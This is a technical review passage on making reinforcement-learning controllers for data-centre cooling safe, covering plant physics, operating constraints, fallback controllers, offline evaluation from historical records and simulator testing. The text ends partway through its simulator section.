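# Safety and reliability of reinforcement learning in data-centre cooling and other physical infrastructure

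## How a cooling plant is controlled and what a learned controller changes

A data centre is a building full of computers. Almost all the electricity the computers use turns into heat, which a cooling plant carries outdoors. The plant's fans, pumps and refrigeration machines also use electricity, and how much they use depends on repeated small decisions about how cold the water should be, how fast the air should move and how many machines should run. In most plants, a program with fixed rules makes these decisions. Since the late 2010s, engineers have also tried reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a controller to choose actions that increase a numerical reward over time. In a cooling plant, the reward is essentially the energy saved.

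Some of the saving comes from running closer to the limits. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) describe most existing controllers as simple, hand-tuned and somewhat conservative. On a large server floor, they aimed to hold temperatures just under the upper bound while using as little fan power and water as possible. A wide margin uses extra power and water every hour. A controller that narrows it has to predict the plant's behaviour accurately, because errors can cause servers to overheat or machines to wear out.

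### The path of the heat

Servers stand in racks, arranged in rows with alternating cold and hot aisles between them. Each server's fans draw air from the cold aisle and blow it into the hot one. The air warms by roughly 6 to 22 K on the way through, according to *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024), written for the US Department of Energy. An air handler, a large fan with a water-cooled coil, takes in the hot air, cools it and returns it to the cold aisle.

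The coil's water, now warmer, flows to a chiller, a refrigeration machine whose compressor moves heat from the chilled-water loop into a separate loop of condenser water. Pumps push the condenser water to a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates, cooling the rest and releasing heat into the outside air. In cold weather the tower can cool the water without the compressor, which engineers call free cooling. In halls with very dense racks, liquid running through metal plates on the chips, rather than air, often carries heat away from the chips.

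The main safety measure in the room is the cold-aisle temperature, which is the temperature of the air entering the servers. ASHRAE, the American engineering society whose guidelines the industry follows, recommends 18 to 27°C and allows 15 to 32°C for class A1 equipment. Staying within the allowable range does not guarantee reliability because, as Van Geet and Sickinger explain, manufacturers test only whether equipment functions across that range.

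Using more power in one machine along this path can reduce the power another needs. If the tower fans run faster, they use more electricity, but the condenser water gets colder and the chiller uses less. The best balance and the best number of chillers to run both depend on the weather and the load. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a plant where two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 700 kW and less than one at about 2.8 MW. Fixed rules capture such trade-offs coarsely, which leaves room for a learned controller to improve on them.

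### Setpoints, feedback loops and rules

Most of the equipment follows setpoints, which are target values for quantities such as water temperature. The lower-level device that moves one measured quantity towards its setpoint is usually a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. It makes corrections based on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

PID controllers are cheap and dependable, but each one uses very little information. On the server floor that Lazic and colleagues describe, each air handler had its own controller, which regulated the temperature of the air leaving that unit. The controllers did not regulate the cold-aisle temperature directly, because the temperature along the racks responds slowly and depends on several air handlers at once. Without coordination, the controllers could settle into a state where some air handlers idled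 while others ran at full capacity, so a supervisory program readjusted them.

In a chiller plant, the corresponding program is the rule-based controller, or sequence of operations. It determines when each machine starts and stops, and its setpoint. It runs within the building management system, the computer system that collects sensor readings and sends commands to the equipment.

### One five-minute step

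RL describes the same plant in four terms. The state is the set of sensor readings at a given moment. An action is a set of commands. The reward is a score for what happened after the action. The policy is the rule, often computed by a neural network, that turns sensor readings into actions. A learned controller is a policy obtained from data and connected to a plant, together with the software that runs it.

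Luo and colleagues, who tried such a controller in two commercial buildings, used 50 readings as the state and the negative of the plant's energy use over five minutes as the reward. An action had twelve parts, with these ranges at one of the sites:

| Command | Range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature leaving each of three chillers (three commands) | 4 to 11°C |
| Chillers running with compressors | 0 to 3 |
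| Chillers in free-cooling mode | 0 to 3 |
| Water temperature in free cooling | 6 to 11°C |
| Cooling towers running | 1 to 3 |
| Cooling-tower water temperature | 4 to 38°C |
| Condenser-water flow | 44 to 341 litres a second |
| Condenser-water pumps running | 1 to 3 |
| Chilled-water pressure difference | 86 to 138 kPa |
| Chilled-water pumps running | 1 to 3 |

Suppose new readings arrive at 14:00 and the software has one minute to respond. It lists possible combinations of commands. With only four values per continuous setting, there would be about ten million, but limits on the commands reduce the list to around 100,000. For every remaining combination, ten neural networks each predict the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 sensors will reach. The networks were trained on the same data from different random starting points.

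Suppose one of those sensors measures the temperature of the water supply, which has an upper limit of 45°F (7.2°C). For one candidate, the ten predictions average 44.5°F with a standard deviation of 0.3°F. The software adds the two, gets 44.8°F and keeps the candidate. Another candidate would save more energy, but its predictions average 44.8°F with a standard deviation of 0.4°F. The sum is 45.2°F, so the software rejects it. (The limit is from Luo and colleagues; the predictions are invented for illustration.) Among the remaining candidates, the software picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In one step out of twenty, it explores instead, trying an action whose effect is uncertain to learn from it.

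The chosen setpoints go to the building management system, which runs its own checks and may change the setpoints. Lower-level control loops then adjust the valves and pumps. At 14:05 new readings come in and the cycle starts again. Once a day, the networks are retrained from scratch on all the data recorded so far.

The 45°F limit also shows how a learned controller can come to depend on a sensor discrepancy in its plant. The chillers' own sensors read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, so a chiller set to 45°F delivered water at 43°F. The policy learned the discrepancy from the data and set the chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F in the pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it saved energy. But if a technician had recalibrated the chiller sensor, the same command would have produced water at 47°F until the networks adapted.

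### The control problem as a formula

In slightly adapted notation, Luo and colleagues look for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}e_t\right]$$

subject, at every step $t$, to

$$x \le a_t \le y \qquad\text{and}\qquad c(s_{t+1},\dots,s_{t+T_c}) \le u .$$

Here $e_t$ is the energy used in step $t$, $\gamma$ is a factor of at most one that can give later steps less weight, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything the policy does not control, such as the weather. The inequality $x \le a_t \le y$ is an action constraint, which limits what the controller may command. The other inequality is an observation constraint, which limits what the plant's sensors may later read. The function $c$ typically takes the highest reading of one sensor over the next $T_c$ steps, and $u$ is the limit on that reading.

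Software can guarantee the action constraints by comparing each command with its bounds before sending it. If the check is written correctly, no forbidden command is sent. The observation constraints apply to readings taken after the command, which also depend on the weather, the servers' workload, the condition of the pumps and the accuracy of the sensor. Luo and colleagues therefore claim only that their controller respects the observation constraints if its prediction model is correct.

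Engineers can give up some of the energy savings in exchange for a safety margin. For example, if water above 45°F is unacceptable, they can forbid setpoints above 44°F. This margin helps with ordinary prediction error but not with a failed pump.

The limits were hard to write down because the building managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable but had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. The final specification had 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. At times the combination left no permitted action, and control went back to the rule-based controller. Some limits were so tight that the rule-based controller broke them too. A violation, meaning a reading outside an observation constraint, is therefore a warning and not necessarily a sign of damage, and its seriousness depends on how well the limit was chosen.

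### How much authority the controller has

The same policy can be nearly harmless or quite dangerous depending on what its output connects to. It is safest when it only gives advice. In *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) replayed a year of records from Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, and looked for small changes that would have saved energy. No proposal raised the coolant supply temperature by more than 1.5°C or cut the flow in any loop below 90% of its recorded value. Each proposal was logged for a human reviewer rather than sent to the plant.

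The reviewer is a safeguard only to the extent that the numbers they see are accurate. Jadhav and Liu estimated the effects while holding the temperature of the returning water at its recorded value, but in a real loop carrying the same heat, the water returns warmer when the flow is lower.

A controller with more authority sends setpoints automatically. The commercial-building system did this, and the closely related system in Google's own data centres still does. PID loops still handle the low-level control, and the machines keep their built-in protections. In the commercial buildings, an operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept recommendations. The system returned control to the rule-based controller if a reading passed a limit by more than a set tolerance, and staff could do the same by hand. A trusted controller that takes over like this is called a fallback controller.

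A learned controller changes plant control most when it commands the equipment directly. Lazic and colleagues replaced the PID loops on their server floor with a learned controller that set the fan speed and water valve of every air handler every 30 seconds. No lower-level controller remained to smooth out a poor command, so they limited each fan and valve to a range known from historical records to be safe, and capped how much each setting could change from one step to the next.

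Caps of this kind protect hardware at the price of speed. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, built a controller for hotel air conditioning whose valves may move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, whatever the neural network proposes. Opening a closed valve fully would take about 50 minutes. In a hotel that means a stuffy room. (Their controller has so far run only in shadow mode, where software logs its advice and never executes it.)

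Giving a learned controller control of only part of a plant can also cause problems, because the control layers interact. In the simulated liquid-cooled plant in *LC-Opt* (2025), a learned controller for the cooling towers increased their power use when the valves near the servers stayed under rule-based control, because the rules moved those valves aggressively. A policy that looks good with one combination of control layers may behave differently with another.

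### What can go physically wrong

Overheating is the obvious danger. One server on the test bed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) had a safety threshold of 45°C at its air inlet. Heat also does slower harm well below such thresholds, without setting off an alarm. According to ASHRAE figures cited in the paper, equipment at 37.5°C fails 1.61 times as often as at 20°C.

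Frequent starting and stopping harms chillers. Luo and colleagues had to keep theirs from switching more than once every two hours, so before stopping a chiller, the controller needed to know that the remaining ones would suffice for two hours. Its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the engineers wrote rules for that decision instead. A mistaken stop also can't be undone quickly. *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage* (Lin, Zhang and VanGilder, 2013), a paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, gives a typical restart time of 10 to 15 minutes after a loss of power, or 4 to 5 minutes for quick-start models.

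A controller rewarded for saving pump energy may learn to reduce water flow too far. Too little water through an air handler or a cold plate leaves heat in the servers, and too little through a chiller can freeze the water inside it or trigger a protective shutdown. Overcooling can cause condensation, because water collects on any pipe, coil or plate colder than the dew point of the surrounding air. Near electronics, that water can cause corrosion or a short circuit. Van Geet and Sickinger advise keeping coils above the dew point, usually with chilled water warmer than 10°C, although their reason is to avoid wasting energy on unnecessary dehumidification.

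The loss of redundancy is harder to see. Plants have spare chillers and pumps so that one can fail without consequence. A controller that saves energy by running the fewest machines, each near full load, may keep every temperature within its limits for months while using up this reserve. Lin and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where cooling capacity exactly matches the heat load, a room that has overheated never cools down again. Neither the energy reward nor a temperature limit reflects the lost reserve until something breaks, so the reserve has to be an explicit constraint.

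### How fast a room warms

A heat balance shows how much time there is to correct a mistake. If servers release heat at a rate $P$, the plant removes it at a rate $Q$, and the room and its contents absorb $C$ joules for each kelvin of warming, then

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - Q .$$

An illustrative room has 1 MW of servers and a heat capacity of 20 MJ per kelvin, which includes the air and the part of the equipment that warms with it in the first minutes. If cooling stops completely, the room warms by 1/20 of a kelvin a second, or 3 K a minute. It reaches 32°C in 100 seconds if it starts at 27°C, the top of ASHRAE's recommended range. If the controller makes a decision every five minutes, the room would warm by 15 K between decisions.

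The figure is realistic. Lin and colleagues put the maximum rate of temperature rise at 5°C a minute or more in the first moments, before walls and equipment have absorbed much heat. Data Center Knowledge's *How Much Time, Once the Cooling Fails?* (2008) reported that when all seven chillers stopped at the Irish company Hosting365, the temperature rose by about 2°C a minute and passed 40°C in places within 15 minutes. *Characterization of Transient Air Temperatures in a Data Center Following Chiller Failure*, by Sundaralingam, Joshi and colleagues, applied the same kind of balance to measurements from a real pump failure.

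Liquid-cooled halls can overheat even faster. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026), an article from the engineering firm Cundall, describes a simulated power failure in which the pumps had no backup supply and the plant had no stored cold water. In the simulation, temperatures passed ASHRAE's limits within seconds. Wild also reports that by the time the chillers restart, the returning water may be hot enough to shut them down again.

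A policy that acts every five minutes cannot protect a room if cooling stops completely; only backup power and tanks of cold water can do that. The policy can affect partial shortfalls and the temperature at which a failure begins. If a poor choice of setpoints leaves the plant removing 95% of the heat, the illustrative room warms by only 0.15 K a minute and takes 33 minutes to get from 27 to 32°C. A monitor and a fallback controller then have time to act, provided that the machines they need are running or can start soon enough. After a complete stop, staff have 200 seconds if the cold aisle starts at 22°C, but only 100 seconds if it starts at 27°C. A controller that saves energy by letting the aisle warm by those five degrees therefore halves the time available in an emergency, even though it breaks no limit.

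### An old list and an open question

Many of these difficulties apply to RL on physical machines generally. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) listed nine of them in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, which later work on cooling still cites. A controller must learn from records that another controller produced, and then from few trials on the real system. It must handle many continuous readings and commands, safety limits it should rarely or never break, conditions that drift or that no sensor measures, and goals that the owner has not fully specified. It must also respond in real time, cope with delayed effects, and give operators the explanations they want. The three researchers added that safety violations will probably be very rare in a plant's records, which leaves little to learn from, and that designers should not explicitly rely on a fallback controller. They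 named data-centre cooling plants among the systems too complex to model properly. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) turned the challenges into an open set of simulated test problems in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. Algorithms have advanced a good deal since then, but *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, finds that evidence from deployment has not kept pace, and Ali and colleagues write that learned controllers for heating and cooling rarely leave the simulator.

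An operator deciding whether to let a new policy control a plant wants evidence beforehand that it is safe, but the most direct evidence of how the plant will respond comes from letting the policy run it. A safe policy must keep readings within their limits, even in weather and workloads it has not yet encountered, and leave enough capacity in reserve to cover a machine failure. What could show that a policy will do this before it runs the plant?

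## Testing a policy on historical records

The easiest evidence to obtain comes from the plant's historical records. A building management system can store readings and commands for years, and analysing them puts no server at risk. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 20 months of records from one server room of a Chinese data centre and 15 months from another, a total of roughly 320,000 five-minute samples.

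Engineers use historical records to train a policy on the records alone, which is called offline reinforcement learning, or to estimate how a given policy would have performed if it had controlled the plant, which is called off-policy evaluation. Both methods depend on how much the old controller varied its commands, and a conventional controller varies them very little.

### Why a fixed controller's records are uninformative

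Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from their plant's rule-based controller. The controller was deterministic, so the same readings always produced the same commands, and many commands never changed in the data set. If a plant has always run two condenser pumps, its records cannot show what would happen with one, no matter how many years they cover.

Commands that do vary cause a subtler problem, because the controller moves them in response to the very temperature they affect. Wang (2026), in *ThermoForce*, a study of heating and cooling in buildings, uses a simple room model:

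$$T_{t+1} = aT_t + g u_t + \text{(weather and a constant)} .$$

Here $u_t$ is how hard the cooling runs, $g$ is its effect on the temperature, and $a$ is the share of the present temperature that carries over to the next step. Suppose the controller opens a valve in proportion to the room's excess over a target $T^*$, so that $u_t = k(T_t - T^*)$. Substituting this gives

$$T_{t+1} = (a + gk)\,T_t - gkT^* + \text{(weather and a constant)} .$$

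The records now determine only the sum $a + gk$. With invented values of $a = 0.98$, $g = -0.5$ and $k = 0.2$, the sum is 0.88. A model with $a = 0.88$ and $g = 0$ fits the same records equally well and predicts that the valve has no effect. So does a model with $a = 0.78$ and $g = +0.5$, which predicts that more cooling warms the room. Another year of records from the same operation would not show which of the three models is correct.

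Wang tested forecasting models on pairs of simulated buildings with identical weather but different thermostat settings. In a Chicago winter, a simple physical model fitted to ordinary records gave the best temperature forecasts, with a typical error of 0.76 K. Its error in predicting the effect of a changed setting was 1.36 K, compared with 0.75 K for a model fitted to records in which the control was deliberately varied. In a Phoenix summer, the model fitted to ordinary records got the direction of the effect right in only 1% of steps. Wang concludes that it predicted cooling would warm the room, but its error equalled that of a forecaster with no control input, so it may have predicted almost no effect.

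Larger models have the same problem. In *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control*, Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested Chronos-2, a forecasting model already trained on many kinds of time series, on simulated heat pumps. Given 21 days of data from normal operation, it forecast room temperature accurately, but its forecast barely changed when they shifted the planned supply temperature by 6 K. A longer history improved the forecasts but did not strengthen the response to this shift. The response approached the right size only when the history contained large random changes in supply temperature.

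*BuilDyn* (Koch, Krug and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version in another simulated building. A model trained on a year of data from a conventional feedback controller correctly predicted the direction of temperature change in 76% of test cases. When the training data came from heating that repeatedly ramped up and down, the figure was 96%. All three studies simulated buildings rather than data centres, but server rooms have the same feedback loops and often a steadier load, which would leave even less variation to learn from.

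### A model that predicted well and ignored the actions

Luo and colleagues encountered this problem in a real plant. When they varied the commands fed into their trained neural networks, the predictions often did not change. The networks relied on the sensor readings alone, which still gave a low prediction error because the commands in the records had barely varied.

This is a serious fault because the controller chose between candidate commands by their predicted effects. If the predictions are all the same, the choice is arbitrary. The penalty for disagreement among the ten networks would not necessarily help, since their predictions will agree if none of them takes the command into account. Published accuracy figures seldom show whether a model is good enough for control. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* finds that researchers rarely connect the accuracy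 of a forecast to the energy it saves.

The remedy was a set of tests similar to software unit tests. Each test starts from a recorded moment, changes one command while holding every other input fixed, and compares the predicted effect with the effect engineers expect. One test raises or lowers the chillers' setpoint by 0.5°F from 42°F (5.6°C) and checks the predicted change in energy use. Another switches from two chillers to one at low load, when running the second chiller wastes energy.

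The expected answers came from cooling engineers and from the records themselves, after the team had picked out moments with comparable load and weather. They ended up with a few dozen relationships and combined them into one score:

$$\text{score} = \operatorname*{mean}_{r}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{d}\ \frac{\left|\hat\Delta_{d,r} - \Delta_{d,r}\right|}{n_r} .$$

For relationship $r$ at recorded moment $d$, $\hat\Delta$ is the predicted change and $\Delta$ is the expected change. The term $n_r$ puts different quantities on a common scale. A lower score is better. This score, rather than ordinary prediction error, became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

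To improve it, the team kept only 50 of the 176 sensor readings and divided the network so that each group of predictions used only relevant inputs. For instance, a water-flow prediction may need only the flow setpoint and a few readings near the pump. The team accepted that ordinary prediction error sometimes got worse.

The networks still modelled one important relationship incorrectly, the effect of the number of condenser-water pumps on energy use. The team therefore dropped the rule-based controller's records and trained only on data from the learned controller. They gave up about ten times as much data as they kept, and the plant produced only about 300 new samples a day. They hypothesise that the fixed rules had tied the pumps so closely to other quantities that the networks could not isolate the pumps' effect. The live experiments were too short to measure how much each remedy contributed.

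These tests are probably the most useful check anyone has made on a cooling model before switching it on, but they cover only relationships that engineers already understand, and they vary only one command at a time. A model could pass them all and still be wrong about an unfamiliar combination, such as low flow with warm water. The average can also hide one dangerous error among dozens of good results. Training on the learned controller's own data can't make the first switch-on safer, because the controller hasn't produced any data by then.

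### Three hours of exploration against a week of records

Lazic and colleagues compared the value of different records directly. They trained the same kind of model on three data sets and let each resulting controller run a server floor for about a day:

- three hours of exploration, in which every fan and valve followed its own random walk within a safe range;
- a week of records from the PID controllers, 56 times as much data;
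- three hours under a controller that always took the command its current model rated best, with no exploration.

The simple average costs of fan power and water were 115.9, 116.6 and 139.9, in unspecified units. Lazic and colleagues warn against comparing these averages directly, because conditions differed between the days and the controller based on PID records strayed furthest from its targets. They therefore kept only periods when temperature and pressure were close to target, and grouped them by the temperature of the incoming water and the server load.

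| Incoming water | Server load (share of maximum) | Exploration, 3 hours | PID records, 1 week | No exploration, 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5°C | up to 0.7 | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| Above 20.5°C | up to 0.7 | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| Up to 20.5°C | above 0.7 | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| Above 20.5°C | above 0.7 | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| All | all | 110.2 | 117.9 | 140.4 |

Compared with the controller based on exploration, the one based on PID records cost 7% more overall, and the one trained without exploration cost 27% more. The bottom row mixes the four conditions in different proportions for each controller, but weighting them equally gives similar results (114, 122 and 143).

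The PID controllers had kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the incoming water temperature. Lazic and colleagues point out that a model could learn that offset instead of the valve's effect. The third data set's poor result is more surprising, because its commands covered a wider range than those in the PID records. But the third set's commands were always the ones the model predicted would work best, so they never varied independently of the readings.

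The trial covered one floor for about a day per controller, so the choice of days could partly explain the 7% gap in particular. It also measured running cost, and all three controllers kept temperatures near their targets most of the time.

### Estimating performance by reweighting the records

Off-policy evaluation tries to avoid a plant model altogether. Its basic method, importance weighting, looks for stretches of the records in which the old controller happened to act as the new policy would have, and counts them more heavily if the old controller rarely acted that way. In the form given by *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), with slightly changed notation, the estimate is

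$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} G_m \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t^m \mid s_t^m)}{\beta(a_t^m \mid s_t^m)} .$$

The records consist of $M$ stretches of $T$ steps each, and $G_m$ is the total reward or cost in stretch $m$, here the energy used. Each fraction is the probability that the new policy $\pi$ would choose the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old controller $\beta$ would choose it. Multiplying the fractions for a stretch gives its weight. With enough data, the estimate is right on average if the old controller sometimes took each action the new policy would take.

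Suppose the old controller picked a certain setpoint 5% of the time, independently at each step, and the new policy always picks it. Each step where the old controller picked that setpoint has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. An hour has twelve five-minute steps, so an hour in which every step matches has a weight of $20^{12}$, or about $4 \times 10^{15}$. The chance of such an hour is 1 in $20^{12}$, so an operator would wait about 470 billion years on average to record one.

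A year of records would almost certainly contain no matching hour. Every weight would then be zero, and so would the estimate of the new policy's electricity use. If one hour did match, the estimate would be far too large.

The method works much better when the two controllers nearly agree. If the old controller chose the new policy's setpoint 90% of the time, 28% of hours would match, each with a weight of about 3.5. But the new policy would then differ so little from the old one that an engineer would learn little from the test. An engineer could also evaluate one step at a time, using the 5% of steps that match, but that would show the effect of using the setpoint once, not of holding it while heat builds up in the room.

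The problem is worse in most plants than in the example because, according to the process-engineering survey, most industrial controllers are deterministic. Wherever the new policy disagrees with the old one, the weight is therefore exactly zero. One refinement divides by the sum of the weights, which prevents absurd totals, and another, doubly robust estimation, combines the weights with a model's predictions. According to the survey, these refinements reduce the random error but do not solve this problem. If no stretch of the records matches the new policy, the first has nothing to average and the second has to rely on its model, which may have ignored the actions.

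The formula also assumes that the plant has not changed. Luo and colleagues saw chillers lose efficiency as deposits built up and regain it after cleaning. Technicians also recalibrated sensors, and during the live experiment engineers made several changes to the software that passed commands to the equipment. Records from before any of these changes therefore come from a somewhat different plant.

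### Why untried actions look too good

A policy trained on historical records tends to choose actions that are missing from them, partly because it selects actions whose predicted results are too optimistic. Suppose a cooling system would draw 500 kW under any of 100 possible commands, and a model predicts the draw for each with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 10 kW. The lowest prediction will be about 475 kW on average, so choosing that command will appear to save 25 kW but will save nothing. The chosen command will tend to be one with a large error, usually because the records contain little data about it.

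Many RL methods then compound the error. They learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$, by repeatedly applying the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') ,$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ again discounts later steps. The maximum picks out whichever next action has the most overrated value, and the update passes that error back to the step before. A controller learning on a live plant would eventually try the action and correct the estimate. Offline, nothing corrects it, and Zhan and colleagues describe how such falsely optimistic values build up until they misdirect the policy.

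Luo and colleagues avoided compounding errors by training their networks on the energy the plant actually used after each recorded action. They also penalised actions on which the networks' predictions disagreed, to guard against choosing one whose value was overestimated.

Other conservative methods build the caution into training. Conservative Q-learning adds a term to the training error, which in its usual form is

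$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\log\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right) ,$$

with both averages taken over the records. Reducing this term lowers the value of whatever actions currently look best and raises the value of the recorded ones, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. Implicit Q-learning, as *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) explains, never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. It estimates the best achievable value from the better outcomes among the recorded ones.

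Zhan and colleagues trained their policy to choose actions with a high estimated value, but penalised it for departing from the recorded action. They also penalised it where two learned models, one predicting forwards in time and the other backwards, contradicted each other. This second penalty is meant to catch physically implausible predictions for commands outside the records.

### What caution costs

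A policy that stays close to the old controller may not improve on it. In *NeoRL-2*, Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) built seven simulated tasks to imitate the records of real control systems, with narrow data, delayed effects, outside disturbances and safety limits. They found that current offline methods often struggled to beat the controller that had produced the data. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) presents a newer method that automatically adjusts the form of its constraint on the policy. This method had the best total score but came first on only four of the seven data sets.

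Some of the lost performance may be avoidable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports results on low-quality records of simulated robots that run or hop. A method with no explicit penalty for untried actions scored 53.1 and 30.3 on two of these data sets, against 38.2 and 16.0 for conservative Q-learning. The best conservative methods scored higher, at 58.5 and 30.7. These results do not justify dropping caution in a server room, because the simulated robots could fall over without causing any harm.

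Estimating the reward conservatively does not guarantee that a policy will keep temperatures within limits. On a 22-server test bed, Zhan and colleagues found that conservative Q-learning used little energy but let the cold aisle exceed its 22°C limit. If the reward trades energy against temperature, a conservative estimate of the total can still favour a warm aisle that saves energy.

Someone also has to decide how cautious the policy should be. Zhan and colleagues tuned the weight on estimated value between 2.5 and 10, and raising it increased the energy savings up to a point. Finding that point from records alone again requires off-policy evaluation.

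### Can records pick out the better policy?

Ranking several candidate policies is easier than predicting the exact performance of one, but the results are mixed here too. In the original *NeoRL* (2021) benchmark, choosing a policy by off-policy evaluation was hardly better than choosing at random. Newer methods do well when the policies' actions resemble those in the records. *RoboFQE* (2026), which evaluates robot policies with a learned value function, reached a correlation of 0.93 between estimated and actual performance on one group of tasks. Adding a policy that acted at random lowered the correlation to 0.54. The random policy's actions were absent from the records, and the method rated it about as highly as the trained policies.

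Even a high correlation can mislead an operator, who will install only one policy. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) points out that a method can rank most candidates correctly and still put a poor one at the top. The paper's procedure uses a learned model to choose which policies to compare, but rejects a candidate only because of real outcomes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robotics, also concludes that off-policy evaluation can help select a policy but cannot validate behaviour that the records do not support.

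There is less evidence for industrial plants. The process-engineering survey describes off-policy evaluation as underexplored in its field and in need of further development before engineers can use it robustly. Zhan and colleagues chose which policies to install by running a series of offline tests and inspecting the commands each policy proposed. But the data centre's operator at first let the chosen policy control only four of a room's ten or eleven cooling units.

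Plants could deliberately collect better records. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), written with recommendation systems in mind, works out how often a system should take each action so that its logs can be used to evaluate other policies. In the setpoint example, much of the difficulty arises because the old controller chooses a setpoint again every five minutes. If it instead chose one at random each hour and held it, still picking the setpoint of interest 5% of the time, each matching hour would have a weight of 20, and a year would contain about 438 such hours.

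*Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes that deliberately varying the controls is often infeasible in occupied buildings because it causes discomfort and extra expense. In a server room, every random setpoint would have to be one the operator already considers safe, so even the improved records would contain no evidence about riskier setpoints.

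## Testing a policy in a simulator

A simulator can test setpoints missing from a plant's records, because overheating a simulated server room does no harm. Engineers can let a policy try any setpoint, run it through a year of weather and count every violation. Most published evidence on learned control of data centres comes from tests like this. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* classified 28 studies of control methods by test setting. Eighteen used only simulation or replayed workloads, and five used physical hardware or a production facility. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the exact shares are uncertain.

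The simulator gap is the difference between how a simulated plant and the real one respond to the same action. The larger this gap, the less a test in the simulator proves about the real plant.

### What simulators leave out

Building-energy programs such as EnergyPlus compute the heat flowing through rooms and equipment, and the power each machine draws. They typically give each room a single air temperature, as if the air were perfectly mixed. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a room model of this kind. In simplified notation, the temperature settles at

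$$T = T_{\text{in}} + \frac{P}{c f} ,$$

where $T_{\text{in}}$ is the temperature of the supply air, $P$ is the heat from the servers, $f$ is the airflow in kilograms a second and $c$ is the heat that a kilogram of air absorbs per kelvin. The equation cannot show a hot spot at one rack. EnergyPlus also advances a room's temperature in steps of at least a minute, so it misses faster interactions between fans and valves.

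Fluid-dynamics programs find the hot spots by dividing the room into small cells and solving for the movement of air and heat through each one. Wang and colleagues needed 396,032 cells for a hall of 299 servers. A calculation of that size is too slow to check many candidate actions within one control step, so they approximated the hall's temperature by an average plus five spatial patterns, which they extracted from 96 simulated cases. In 36 further cases, the approximation differed from the detailed simulation by about half a degree on average. This figure doesn't include the detailed simulation's own error against a real hall.

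Models fitted to plant data run fast but are unreliable in conditions missing from the records. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on data from a conventional controller, and it predicted poorly when the room became hotter than in those data. When they trained it on data from random commands, which included overheating, the error fell below 0.5°C. The heat-balance equation, fitted only to the conventional controller's data, was accurate to within 0.9°C on average because it already fixes the direction in which supply temperature and airflow act. The models in the previous section that got the direction of cooling wrong had to learn it from the records.

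In the strict sense, a digital twin is a model of one particular plant that exchanges data with it continuously. Sensor readings correct the model, and the model's results inform decisions about the plant. Engineers also use the term more loosely for a model calibrated against a plant's records and then run separately.

Calibration means choosing the model's unknown parameters $\theta$ to minimise the squared error

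$$\sum_i \left(y_i - \hat y(x_i,\theta)\right)^2$$

between measurements $y_i$ and predictions $\hat y$ under the recorded conditions $x_i$. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, did this for a twin of a real data centre. They modelled the building from its layout and the machines from manufacturers' specifications. Next they ran EnergyPlus with many different settings, trained a faster approximate model on the results, and used the plant's records to calibrate the twin. The remaining average error was 1.1% for chiller power, 2.9% for chilled-water pump power and 1.9% for the power of the whole cooling plant.

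Those errors are small, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* cites automatic calibration that brought simulated temperatures within a degree of measurements in production halls. But a fit to historical records is weak evidence that a simulator is accurate at settings the plant has rarely used. Zhang and colleagues' list of errors also omits the temperature and humidity of the air entering the servers, the two quantities their policies had to keep within limits.

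### Why penalties require overheating

Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*, connected EnergyPlus to standard RL software and publicly released the interface. Their policy set the supply-air temperature and airflow for two simulated server rooms. The rooms used 22% less power under this policy than under EnergyPlus's built-in controller, while temperatures stayed in a similar range.

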